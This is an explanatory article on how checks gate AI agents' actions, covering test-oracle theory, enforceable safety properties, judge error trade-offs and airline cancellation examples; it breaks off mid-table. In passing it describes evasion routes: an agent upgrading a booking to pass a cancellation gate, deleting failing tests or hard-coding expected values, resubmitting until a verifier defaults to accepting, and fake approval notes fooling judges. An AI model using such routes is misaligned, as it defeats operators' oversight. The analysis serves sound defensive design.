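# Who Decides Whether a Safety Condition Is Met When an AI Agent Is Governed by Checks

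## How a check decides whether an agent may act

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as editing a file or sending a payment. Companies that run agents often let them take an action only when a check reports that some condition holds. For example, a coding agent may merge its change only if the tests pass, and a customer-service agent may pay a refund only if the rules allow it. A safety predicate is a condition that must be true of a proposed action before the action goes ahead. A gate allows or blocks the action based on whether the predicate is judged to be true. A person or a system has to make that judgment, and can get it wrong.

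Gates exist because many tools carry out any well-formed request. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) simulates an airline and a shop where agents serve customers played by a second language model. The software enforces some of the company's rules, such as by returning an error when a payment method is missing from the customer's profile. Other rules exist only in a policy document that the agent reads. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark's successor, gives the airline's policy in full, including a warning that the booking system does not check whether a cancellation meets the rules. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) calls such a tool policy-permissive. The tool cancels any booking that exists, and a cancellation that breaks the rules produces no error.

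### One cancellation, from proposal to database

The airline's policy has one absolute bar and four alternative grounds. If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent may not cancel and has to hand over to a human. Otherwise it may cancel if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, if the airline cancelled the flight, if the booking is in business class, or if the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. As a predicate:

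may cancel = no leg flown AND (booked in last 24 hours OR airline cancelled OR business class OR (insured AND reason covered))

Booking 4WQ150, from the sample data that Yao and colleagues published, is a business-class round trip between Dallas and Los Angeles for three people, without insurance, at a total price of $4,986. The customer booked it on 2 May 2024, and the outbound flight leaves on 22 May. The simulated time is 3 p.m. on 15 May. Suppose the customer now asks to cancel. The agent reads the record and issues a tool call, `cancel_reservation`, with the booking number as its argument. The call is only a proposal at this point, and the database has not changed.

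Reddy and colleagues define a gate as a function that takes the tool's name, the arguments and the current state of the database, and returns either allow or reject. It runs after the agent issues the call and before the tool executes. For a cancellation, the gate has to determine five facts.

| Part of the rule | Where the fact can come from | Booking 4WQ150 |
|---|---|---|
| No leg flown | Flight dates and status | True |
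| Booked in last 24 hours | Creation time in the booking record, and the clock | False |
| Airline cancelled the flight | Flight status | False (let us suppose) |
| Business class | Cabin field in the booking record | True |
| Insurance covers the reason | Insurance field, and the customer's own account | False |

One ground is enough, so the gate returns "allow". The tool runs, the status of the booking changes to "cancelled", and the airline owes a refund. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) uses the term "commit" for the moment the database changes. If the gate had rejected the call, the tool would not have run. The agent would have received a reason instead of a result and could have looked for another way to help.

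### Four deciders behind one verdict

The gate's verdict on 4WQ150 depended on whoever wrote the rule, whoever supplied the facts that the gate read, whatever computed the answer from those facts, and whoever could change any of these. Each can be at fault even when the others work perfectly.

If the person who encodes the airline's cancellation rule leaves out the insurance ground, the check will block a cancellation that the policy allows for an insured customer who falls ill. A smaller omission can allow cancellations that the policy forbids. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) contains instructions for an airline agent that restate the rule. The restated insurance ground requires only that a customer in economy or basic economy bought insurance, and omits the requirement that the insurance cover the reason for cancelling. An insured customer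 who cancelled only because their plans changed would therefore get the cancellation.

Often one party writes the policy and another, which may be a machine, writes the rule that enforces it. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a language model turned policy documents into rules for a gate. It turned a clause about authenticating the customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could get past it. Another policy told a telephone company's agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request, but the resulting rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the company has reason to send one. Both rules look sensible at a glance. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which describes a system that generates whole workflows from policies, acknowledges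 that the workflows may repeat mistakes in the policy or add restrictions with no basis in it, and calls for policy owners to review them.

A gate can apply the right rule correctly and still make the wrong decision if its facts are wrong. If a clerical error had put "economy" in the cabin field of 4WQ150, all four grounds would have failed, and a customer who paid for business class would have lost the refund. Even when the database is accurate, the gate may not receive all the relevant facts. Im tested gates that read a digest of the evidence. In the episodes Im traced, the digest left out details such as the order's status and the fact that the customer had proved their identity, and the gates rejected valid requests.

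Customers also supply facts, and these can be false. In one benchmark task, a customer gives a false booking time to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Reddy and colleagues' gate takes the time from the database, so the lie has no effect. Yu and colleagues' gate accepts facts from tool results and the customer's messages, but never from the agent. If an attacker tricks the agent into asserting that the customer approved a transfer, that assertion never enters the gate's store of facts. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) also lists whether sensitive fields come from trusted sources among the things a check on agents can examine.

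Part of the cancellation rule still depends on the customer's word alone. The airline's insurance covers health and weather, but no field in the booking record shows whether a passenger is ill. A gate can require the customer to state a reason, but it can't establish that the reason is true without another source, such as a doctor's letter, which someone then has to judge.

The check must then combine the rule and the facts into a verdict. Reddy and colleagues use gates written as short pieces of Python code. Even short code can be wrong, and a bug in their gates for the simulated shop blocked corrected requests that the shop's own tools would have accepted. If the code crashes, their gates let the call through, to avoid blocking legitimate work by accident. For conditions such as confirmation and authorisation, Yu and colleagues prefer rules that block when the supporting fact is missing.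 Neither default is obviously right for every action, since a refund of $4,986 and a change of seat don't call for the same caution. When the code crashes or a fact is missing, whoever chose the default has decided whether the agent may act.

Operators who cannot reduce a condition to code may use a judge, a language model instructed to decide whether an action or a record of actions meets the condition. Im describes an episode in which a customer asks for a cancellation that the policy does not allow. The agent cancels anyway, the conversation ends politely, and the judge passes the conversation. Im's judge was marking finished conversations, so it could not stop the cancellation, but a gate that relied on the same judgment would have allowed it.

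Finally, an agent may be able to change the data that the check reads. An agent with general write access to the database could overwrite the booking date to satisfy the 24-hour ground, but it could also change the result without special access. For example, the agent may not cancel a week-old, uninsured economy booking with all its flights still ahead. But the policy that Barres and colleagues give also lets any customer who has not yet flown change cabin by paying the difference in fare. If the agent first moves the booking to business class and then proposes the cancellation, the gate reads the new value in the cabin field and returns allow. Neither step breaks a written rule, but the policy leaves open whether the airline meant business class to include a booking upgraded five minutes earlier. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), a study of ambiguous policies that make agents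 look mistaken, lists both the cancellation clause and the cabin-change clause.

A common precaution is to prevent the agent from tampering with the check. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) treats the agent as untrusted and places the enforcement layer entirely outside it. This protects the rule and the computation, but it gives less protection to the facts the rule relies on, because an airline agent's job is to change bookings. To catch the upgrade, the rule would have to check how the cabin field was set to "business" as well as whether it is. The system in that paper records which messages, tool results and approvals influenced a proposed action, so a rule could at least be written to check this.

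### The right answer and two ways to miss it

Software testers use the term test oracle for whatever decides whether observed behaviour is acceptable, whether that is a rule, a reference program, a model or a person. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a predicate on a sequence of things done to a system and things observed in response. An oracle can be partial, so it may have no answer for some behaviour. The paper contrasts this with the ground truth, an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer but can be consulted only in trivial cases. A gate needs its oracle before the action is committed, when there is only a proposal to examine. A check after the commit can inspect the result, but it is too late to save the booking.

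A false pass occurs when a check reports that a condition holds but it does not, as when the customer who changed plans was allowed to cancel because of irrelevant insurance. A false rejection occurs when the condition holds but the check reports that it fails, as with the business passenger recorded as "economy". Testers call a check sound if it gives no false passes and complete if it gives no false rejections. A check that refuses every cancellation gives no false passes but also blocks every valid cancellation, so a figure for one kind of error means little without the other.

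To count either error, a researcher needs to know the right answers, and in benchmarks people write these down. In τ-bench, an annotator records the database changes that each task should produce, and a program checks whether the agent's final database matches the result of those changes. Yao and colleagues concede that a match does not prove correct conduct. An agent might process a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which violates the policy but still produces the expected database. The recorded answers can also be wrong. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks, 24 of the 50 have known faults in their grading or specification. Some of the tasks that Princeton removed for its cleaned-up version have answer keys that cancel flights the policy forbids cancelling. A gate that correctly blocked one of those cancellations would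 have been counted as making a false rejection. An answer key is therefore better treated as another oracle, usually carefully made but fallible, than as ground truth.

### When the condition is "all tests pass"

Coding agents work under a condition that seems much more objective, which is that all tests pass. A test is a small program that runs part of the code and compares what happens with what should happen. A developer who reads the test report before deciding what to do treats "all tests pass" as one piece of evidence among several. But if a build system merges the change into the shared code or releases it to users as soon as the last test passes, "all tests pass" is a safety predicate that gates the merge or release.

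The literal predicate is easy to check by running the tests and counting the failures. But the tests stand in for people's actual reason to release a change, which is that it does what it should and breaks nothing else. The false pass that matters is therefore a faulty change whose test report shows no failures.

The airline's four deciders all have counterparts here. Whoever wrote the tests decided what counts as correct, and may have left out a case, just as someone might leave out the insurance. The facts are the results of one run on one machine, and a flaky test may give a different result later on the same code. The program that runs the tests computes the verdict, and if it doesn't count skipped tests as failures, it can report success for a suite in which every test was skipped. A coding agent often has permission to edit the tests, since writing tests is part of its job, so it could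 delete one that fails. It could also leave the tests alone and write code that returns the expected values only for the inputs they use, which satisfies the predicate without implementing the behavior the tests were meant to check.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish what a check with given information cannot decide, however well the check is built. Definitions like those of Barr and colleagues let us derive these limits, but not how often a check at a real airline will err. Reviews show which techniques people have tried and what they can cite to defend each technique's verdict when someone challenges it. The 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that Barr and colleagues gathered are good evidence of where researchers put their effort, but weak evidence that any particular technique works.

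Measuring how often a problem occurs requires observing checks in use. Observation can show how often tests in a working project fail for reasons unrelated to the code, under conditions that no experimenter would think to reproduce, but so many things vary at once that causes are hard to separate. Experiments are better at identifying causes. Reddy and colleagues ran the same agent on the same tasks with and without gates, so a difference beyond chance is reasonable evidence that the gates caused it. However, experiments cover a narrower range of conditions. The positive result from Reddy and colleagues comes from one simulated airline with 50 tasks, and they tested the gates on the same tasks they had available when writing the gates.

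## Theory: what a check can and cannot establish

Elaine Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-testable Programs*, called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if one exists in theory but getting the right answer takes too much effort in practice. Often this is because people wrote the program to find an answer that nobody had. Other programs produce more output than anyone could check. Weyuker noted that a tester can often still recognise some results as wrong. For example, someone who can't calculate the exact refund on a ticket still knows that it shouldn't exceed the fare.

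Gates have the same problem. An airline can't send a doctor to every insured passenger who cancels because of illness, and confirming that a code change breaks nothing else could require testing every use of the code. In practice, the operator settles for an easier check.

### Soundness, completeness and the check that always passes

Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, give definitions for comparing a cheaper check with the right answer. They built on an older framework that required of an oracle only that it pass every correct program. An oracle that passes everything meets that requirement, so they added a second one. Write corr(t, p, s) if program p behaves correctly, according to s, when it runs test t, and write o(t, p) if the oracle passes that run. Then the oracle is

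complete if corr(t, p, s) ⇒ o(t, p)

sound if o(t, p) ⇒ corr(t, p, s)

The s stands for what the software should do, which may differ from any written requirements. Barr and colleagues define the same two properties using the ground truth G. An oracle D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a) and complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), where a is the behaviour being judged. For a gate, a is the proposed action and whatever happened before it.

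An oracle that passes every action is complete, because it never rejects an acceptable one. It is also useless, because it lets every violation through. It would be sound only if no violation ever occurred, and then nobody would need a gate. An oracle that rejects every action is trivially sound, because it never passes a violation. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), on checking agents' actions before they run, therefore uses two scores: the share of actions that the check admits correctly, which is zero if it rejects everything, and the share of admitted actions that don't fail silently.

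Most real checks are neither sound nor complete. Staats and colleagues give the example of an oracle that falsely rejects 1.3334 because the expected value is 1⅓, although the application doesn't need more precision. They think oracles are rarely sound, because an oracle that checks only some of a program's outputs will miss faults in the rest. The τ-bench answer key has this weakness because it compares only final databases.

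Barr and colleagues also define a probabilistic oracle, which accepts a given behaviour with some probability. Roughly, it is sound if it accepts with a probability clearly above one half only when the behaviour is acceptable, and complete if it does so whenever the behaviour is acceptable. If it is both, a tester can ask it many times and become as confident as they like in the majority answer. Repeated asking would help with a judge that gives varying answers on a hard case, but not with one that misreads the same policy clause every time, because that judge does not meet these conditions and would repeat its error.

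### When two histories look the same

Some errors come from the information that reaches the check, and improving the check will not remove them. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, proves a simple version of this. Suppose two histories produce the same observations but require different verdicts. A monitor that receives only those observations must give both the same verdict, so it gets one wrong. Conversely, if no such pair exists, some function from observations to verdicts is always right, although the proof doesn't show how to build it.

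In the earlier example, an economy passenger upgrades to business class and cancels five minutes later. The airline might decide that such upgrades don't count. A gate that reads only the cabin field would still receive "business" both for this passenger and for one who bought business class months ago. It could allow both, which is a false pass for the first passenger, or reject both, which is a false rejection for the second. A larger model reading only that field would have the same limitation.

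Lost information can be easy to overlook. A monitor can't distinguish approval for one task from approval for another if the events it receives carry no task identifier. Ferrando also considers a rule that approval must appear among the last six observations. If an engineer filters out diagnostic messages to reduce clutter, an old approval can move back into the last six and count as recent.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

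Many rules concern a whole run rather than one action. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which of them a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a bad one. Such a monitor can't observe what the program will do later, or what it would have done in other circumstances, so whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. Once a run has broken the rule, no continuation may repair it, because the program might halt at that point. Every violation must also be detectable after a finite number of steps. Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties.

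One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". In the second state, the monitor stops the program if it tries to send a message.

No finite history can prove a violation of the rule "every request eventually gets an answer", because the answer could still come. The rule is therefore not a safety property. Rules about what a message reveals can fail to be safety properties for a different reason. A clinic's agent might answer "I can't discuss that" only when the patient has tested positive. The reply contains no private data, yet anyone who knows the pattern learns the diagnosis. Detecting this requires comparing the reply with what the agent would have said if the patient had tested negative, which a single run doesn't contain. A gate can search outgoing messages for names and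 account numbers, but their absence doesn't establish that a message reveals nothing private. Schneider notes that monitors said to control information flow actually enforce a different rule that implies the intended one.

A rule must be a safety property to be enforceable, but not every safety property is enforceable. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds" is a safety property, since a violation shows at the 61st second, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing. If the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program.

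Stopping a program can leave its work undone without breaking any safety property, because a program that does nothing breaks none. Schneider describes a rule that forbids a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver the service. The seller can comply by taking the money and halting. The stronger rule, that payment guarantees service, is not a safety property.

Current systems for agents reflect this division. *Soteria* (2026) describes a monitor that adds each proposed tool call to the history, with no result yet, and checks the safety rules before the tool runs. The monitor checks "eventually" obligations when the task ends, when it can report that the agent never sent the promised receipt but no tool call remains to block.

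### Enforcement relative to given answers

Agents add two difficulties, because their actions are often irreversible and the rules may depend on facts that no program computes reliably. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) develops the theory using the example of an assistant that sends email and transfers money under three rules. The assistant must not email personal information to anyone outside an approved list, transfer more than a fixed total to any recipient in a day, or send anything after the user revokes access.

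Ray's gate receives the history of actions that took effect, the proposed action, and a set of predicate bits, which are true-or-false answers to questions such as "does this email contain personal information?" The first theorem takes these bits as given and correct. Under the theorem, the gate must ensure that the actions that take effect never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes, and it must never block or alter anything in a run that complies.

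Ray proves that such a gate exists exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate's memory can track whether the history is still good. The easy half of the proof is building the gate, which tracks the history and blocks any action that would turn it bad. For the other half, if the rule is not a safety property, then some endless run breaks it even though every finite beginning of that run could still have continued into a compliant one. The gate must allow each action in that run because the history up to that point could still belong to a compliant run, so it allows the whole bad run.

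For example, under the rule "Every payment is eventually confirmed", the gate must decide on a payment when the agent proposes it, before any confirmation arrives. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with a run in which the confirmation would have followed. If it allows the payment and no confirmation comes, the money has gone and the rule is broken. Monitors called edit automata avoid this dilemma by holding the payment back until the confirmation arrives. Ray's gate can't do this because it must settle each action as the agent proposes it. Substituting a different action or choosing at random doesn't help.

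The operator can usually change the rule to one that a gate can enforce. "Every payment is confirmed within 24 hours" and "No payment without an earlier confirmation" are both safety properties, but a gate can enforce only the second. The first runs into Schneider's problem with clocks, because once the payment has gone out, nothing the gate blocks will make the confirmation arrive in time.

### A payment limit, and what it must count

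Suppose the rule limits each payment to 1,000. An agent makes five payments of 1,000 to the same recipient. Each satisfies the rule, and 5,000 leaves the account. If whoever wrote the rule meant to cap the total loss at 1,000, the last four are false passes, even though the gate applied the written rule correctly.

A cumulative limit needs memory. The gate keeps a running total, spent, and allows a payment v only if

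spent + v ≤ 1,000

The first payment passes because 0 + 1,000 is within the limit, and `spent` becomes 1,000. The second would bring the total to 2,000, so the gate blocks it. It blocks the other three for the same reason.

This rule still depends on what the total covers. Ray's version keeps one total per recipient per day, so an agent could pay 1,000 to each of five recipients, or pay 1,000 just before midnight and 1,000 just after. A shared total across recipients would prevent the first. The date has to come from a trusted clock, because an agent that supplied its own dates could start a new day whenever it reached the limit.

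The total should also count only payments that happened, not every payment the agent attempted. Ferrando distinguishes the two. If blocked attempts counted, one rejected request for 5,000 would use up the limit, and the gate would then refuse a legitimate payment of 500. Timing matters too, because if two payments of 600 arrive together and the gate checks both against a total of zero, it approves both and 1,200 goes out.

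Ferrando proves that a gate prevents every violation of a safety property under four conditions:

- Every effect passes through the gate.
- Decisions and effects happen one at a time, so that the gate checks the real history.
- The gate rejects every action that would make the history bad.
- A rejection, or a failure of the gate, really stops the action.

The last condition is easy to give up for convenience, as Reddy and colleagues did with their default for crashes. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests a verifier that gives the agent three attempts per turn and then accepts the last proposal by default so that the conversation can continue. The paper counts any resulting violation against the agent, which is fair for an experiment, but if an operator copied the design, an agent could get an unsafe action accepted by proposing it until the attempts ran out.

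It would be useful to check a set of rules before relying on it, for instance to find out whether it can ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can answer this question for every set of rules if the rule language has two counters that can rise, fall and be tested for zero. A program can answer it for every set of rules in a narrower language, where counters only rise and rules compare them only with fixed numbers. That language can still express spending caps and revocation. *Tether* (2026) goes further for particular policies. A language model writes a proof that the policy preserves stated invariants over action sequences of any length, and the proof checker Lean verifies the proof. A person still has to supply the invariants. For the first rule above, Lean would accept a proof that no single payment exceeds 1,000, but the rule would still allow the five payments.

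How much of this applies in practice depends on how many rules require no judgment. According to *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), explicit rules in code can enforce 74% of the security and safety requirements in three agent benchmarks, often by simply validating a call's arguments. Real companies' policies may be vaguer than those in the benchmarks.

### The trade-off for a fallible judge

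The operator may have only a judge to answer a question like "does this email contain personal information?" The judge gives each action a risk score, and the gate blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. The gate's miss rate is the share of violations it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of valid actions it blocks.

Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. For any given information and tolerated miss rate, there is a lowest possible false-block rate. Plotting this minimum against the miss rate gives a trade-off curve, and no threshold or combination of judges using the same information can get below it. More information can improve the best possible rule and can't make it worse. A particular judge may still do worse with a longer prompt, since it isn't the best possible rule.

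The trade-off is easy to calculate for one of Ray's synthetic judges. Its scores for valid actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for violations follow a normal distribution with mean 2.5 and the same standard deviation. Moving the threshold gives these results.

| Violations missed | Valid actions blocked |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 43% |

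An operator who moves large sums might accept the last row, but one who changes seats on flights probably wouldn't. At a given miss rate, at least one violation is more likely to get through over a long run. If an agent proposes 20 violations and each independently has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A real judge's errors probably aren't independent, since it may make the same mistake 20 times or not at all.

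The operator can also set the threshold from a sample of known violations, which guarantees a limit on the average miss rate whatever the shape of the score distribution. To hold misses to 5% on a single action, Ray's procedure needs at least 19 known violations, and with fewer it blocks everything. Dividing the same 5% risk over a run of 20 steps raises the minimum to 399. Ray gives another version that avoids the division by calibrating on whole runs, but it needs a sample of comparable runs. With the 35 violations in Ray's main dataset split in half for calibration and testing, all 23 judges met the 5% target only by blocking everything.

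The guarantee also assumes that violations in use resemble those in the sample. An attacker has an incentive to make them different. In Ray's tests, 8 of 11 judges missed violations more often when shown a short note claiming that an administrator had already given approval.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

A judge's error rates alone don't determine what share of a gate's blocks are right, because that also depends on how common violations are. If 1% of 10,000 proposed actions are violations, a judge that misses 5% of violations and wrongly blocks 2% of valid actions will block 95 violations and 198 valid actions, so only about 32% of its blocks will be right.

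| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Valid actions | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

The gate gives 5 false passes and 198 false rejections. Only 95 of its 293 blocks are right, or about 32%, although the judge's two error rates look low. If π is the share of violations, the share of blocks that are right, which statisticians call precision, is

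precision = π × (1 − miss rate) / [π × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − π) × false-block rate]

With the same judge, precision rises to 84% if 10% of actions are violations and falls below 5% if one in a thousand is. Published precision figures therefore depend on how common violations are in the test sample. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One of the detectors they trained ranks a random attack above a random harmless session about 88% of the time, but at a 2% attack rate it raises roughly 12 false alerts for every true one. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a similar fall in precision for a detector that catches 63% of failed runs and wrongly flags 10% of successful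 ones. Its precision is 25% if one run in twenty fails and 6% if one in a hundred does.

A gate with low precision can still be worth using. The gate in the table cut violations from 100 to 5, which may justify 198 needless interruptions if each violation would have emptied an account. But a person reviewing its blocks would have to overturn about two in every three, and the time this takes counts against the gate.

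### What the agent does after a block

The table assumes that the agent would propose the same 10,000 actions with or without the gate. That is reasonable for marking old records but probably wrong for a live agent, which receives the rejection and tries something else.

Ray uses two imaginary systems to show why collecting more records of ungated runs can't fix this. In both systems, the agent's first proposed action is a violation half the time. The judge gives every action the same score, so it can't tell violations from valid actions. If the first action goes through, the second is always valid. The two systems therefore produce identical records when no gate is present, and the judge's measured accuracy is the same in both. They differ only after the gate blocks the first action. The next action is then harmless in system A, but in system B the agent proposes a new action that is again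 a violation half the time.

An operator who tolerates no violations must block the first action in either system, which blocks a valid action half the time. In system A the operator blocks no other valid actions, so the average is 0.5 valid actions blocked per run. In system B the operator must also block the second action, which raises the average to 1. The operator could not have learned which system they had from any analysis of the ungated records.

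If the operator knows how the agent responds to blocks, Ray's theory gives the best gate for a finite model of the process. In one two-step example with a 5% limit on risk, a gate that remembers the full history blocks an average of 0.55 valid proposals per run, compared with 1.14 for the best fixed threshold. Nobody has such a model for a real agent, so the operator has to run the agent with the gate in place.

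Ray did this with a small agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data that agents read. In 389 paired runs with and without one gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. In those 5 cases, blocking one action led the agent into a different attack. For a second, more permissive gate, the counts were 29 and 22, so its benefit could easily be chance. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) also found that a block can redirect an agent rather than end the run. In the system it tested, a block could change whether a later sensitive call received the usual security check.

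Agents may also fail to recover after a verifier blocks an action. Sah and colleagues' verifiers intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94% of episodes, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. The experiments used two small models, with 9 and 20 billion parameters, and stronger agents may well recover better. Still, the number of intercepted actions was a poor guide to how many customers got what they were entitled to.

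### Who makes the predicate bits true

Ray's exact result covers only whether the gate applies the rule correctly to the bits it receives. For the transfer limit, those bits depend on amounts, recipients and dates, which the operator can take from payment records and a trusted clock. The email rule depends on whether a message contains personal information. If a faulty component outputs "no" for an email containing a passport number, the gate sends the email. This is consistent with the theorem, because the gate applied the rule correctly to the wrong bit.

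Approval works the same way, because the gate can't rely on the agent's claim to have it. Ferrando notes that a gate can use a single trusted "approved" bit without seeing the credential behind it, but only if something else validates the credential and ties it to this action. The operator then has to ask how that validator establishes both.

Schneider recognised a version of the problem for ordinary programs. The rule against sending after reading a file works only if the monitor's definition of "send" covers every way the program can send a message. Someone who understands the program has to find all of these ways, and an agent with a general command line could have very many.

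Adding a human reviewer doesn't remove the assumption. Ray's results extend to a gate that refers blocked actions to a reviewer, provided the reviewer always returns a safe action. Ray makes no claim about reviewers who make mistakes.

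## Reviews of test oracles: where a verdict gets its authority

Since the 1970s, software testers have looked for ways to supply the kind of answer that Ray's theorem assumes. Barr and colleagues sort the 694 publications in their survey into four classes, according to the information the tester has for reaching a verdict.

| Class | What the verdict rests on | Example | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
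| Specified | A formal description of intended behaviour | An equation that the program's operations must satisfy | 317 |
| Derived | Documents, past runs or other versions of the program | The previous release gave the same output | 245 |
| Implicit | General knowledge that applies to nearly all programs | The program must not crash | 76 |
| No automated oracle | A person's judgment | A tester reads the output and decides | 56 |

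One early specified oracle concerns a stack, a pile of items where a program can add or remove only the top one. The specification is an equation stating that adding an item and then removing it leaves the stack as it was, unless the stack was already full. A checker runs the program's operations and compares the result with what the equation predicts. If they differ, either the program or the equation is wrong, and someone has to find out which.

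Implicit oracles need no knowledge of what a program is for, so they work on almost anything, but they catch only blatant failures such as crashes. They would miss an airline's AI agent cancelling the wrong booking if no software crashed. In the last class, a person decides, and research aims to reduce how much that person has to check, for instance by dividing the inputs into groups that should behave alike and testing one input from each.

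Barr and colleagues found the publications by searching for keywords they chose for each class, so the totals depend partly on those keywords. Even so, the largest class needs a formal specification, which most testers in industry don't have. According to the same survey, specifications also go out of date quickly where they exist. A company with a written refund policy is better off than many testers, although its policy is in English and someone still has to interpret it.

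### What derived oracles take on trust

The previous version of a program is often the easiest oracle to obtain. If a change is only meant to fix one bug, everything else should behave as before, and a regression test checks that it does. The tester trusts that the old version was right and that the requirements are still the same. Suppose the airline extends its cancellation window from 24 hours to 48. A test recorded from the old system expects a refusal after 30 hours, so it fails on the correct new code. Barr and colleagues describe the repair as a new oracle built from the old one:

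new oracle(a) = changed rule(a) if the change covers a, otherwise old oracle(a)

Somebody still has to write the changed rule and decide which cases it covers.

A tester can also infer rules from runs of the current program. Daikon, a tool by Ernst and colleagues, starts with a list of candidate conditions on the program's variables. It runs the program on a set of inputs and discards each candidate that any run violates. The remaining conditions are called "likely invariants", and a later run that breaks one counts as a failure.

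Suppose the candidate conditions for a refund program include "the refund is at most the fare" and "the refund is more than zero". If every recorded refund was above zero and none exceeded the fare, Daikon keeps both conditions, and the second will reject a correct refund of zero. If a bug made one recorded refund larger than the fare, Daikon discards the first condition, which was the useful one. The tester therefore trusts that the recorded runs were correct and that they covered enough cases. An operator who derived a gate's rules from logs of past agent actions would rely on the same two assumptions.

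Barr and colleagues also class metamorphic relations, which compare the outputs of related runs, as derived oracles. Another derived oracle is a second program, written by someone else from the same requirements. The tester runs both programs on each input and investigates when they disagree. This method is most appealing when nobody knows the right answers, because the tester never has to work one out. N-version programming applies the same idea to live systems by running several programs side by side and using the majority answer.

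If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million. But people who write programs separately may still make the same mistakes, and then the programs can agree on a wrong answer.

### Do separately written programs fail independently?

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same requirements and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that a shared set wouldn't filter out shared faults.

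Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst gave correct results on 99% of the tests.

The programs' failures were not independent, though. If they had been, two or more programs would have been expected to fail together on about 126 tests, given each program's failure rate. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such tests and rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

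Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. More than one tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought none of the shared faults came from ambiguous requirements. They suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

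How much this matters depends on which two programs a tester compares. Program 22 failed more often than any other, on 9,656 tests, but program 3 failed on only 52 of those, so comparing the two would have exposed nearly all of program 22's failures. In contrast, program 20, from California, failed on all 323 tests that program 8, from Virginia, failed. Comparing those two could still have caught some of program 8's failures if they gave different wrong answers. For the same reason, 1,255 is an upper limit on the number of tests where two programs agreed on a wrong result.

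The experiment covered one problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their studies. Knight and Leveson concluded only that a second program may add less reliability than the independence calculation predicts. Some proponents of N-version programming objected, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of misdescribing the work. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need.

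Cost used to limit the method, since N programs cost roughly N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people are experimenting with them again. But ten programs from one model share its training and probably many of its misconceptions. If even students in two different states made the same mistakes, agreement among those ten programs is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independently written ones.

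### Source, form and mechanism

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, review 83 peer-reviewed studies in which a language model writes a test oracle or acts as one. They ask what a verdict's source of authority is, meaning what someone would point to in defending the verdict. They separate this source from the oracle's form, such as an assertion (a line of code that fails unless a condition holds), and from the mechanism that produces the verdict, such as running the assertion or asking a judge.

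Their running example is a function, `isLeapYear`, that should return true for leap years. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400, so the function should return false for 1900. A tester might write `assert isLeapYear(1900) == False` from the written calendar rule, and a model might write the same line from memory. The two tests have the same form and mechanism but different sources. Someone who doubts the tester's version can look up the rule.

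Suppose the programmer forgot the rule for century years, so the function returns true for 1900. Whether a test catches this bug depends on where its verdict comes from. The verdicts in this table follow from Mughal and Bilal's definitions, and the last column shows how many of the 83 studies rely mainly on each source.

| Source of authority | What one would point to | Verdict on the faulty function | Studies |
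|---|---|---|---|
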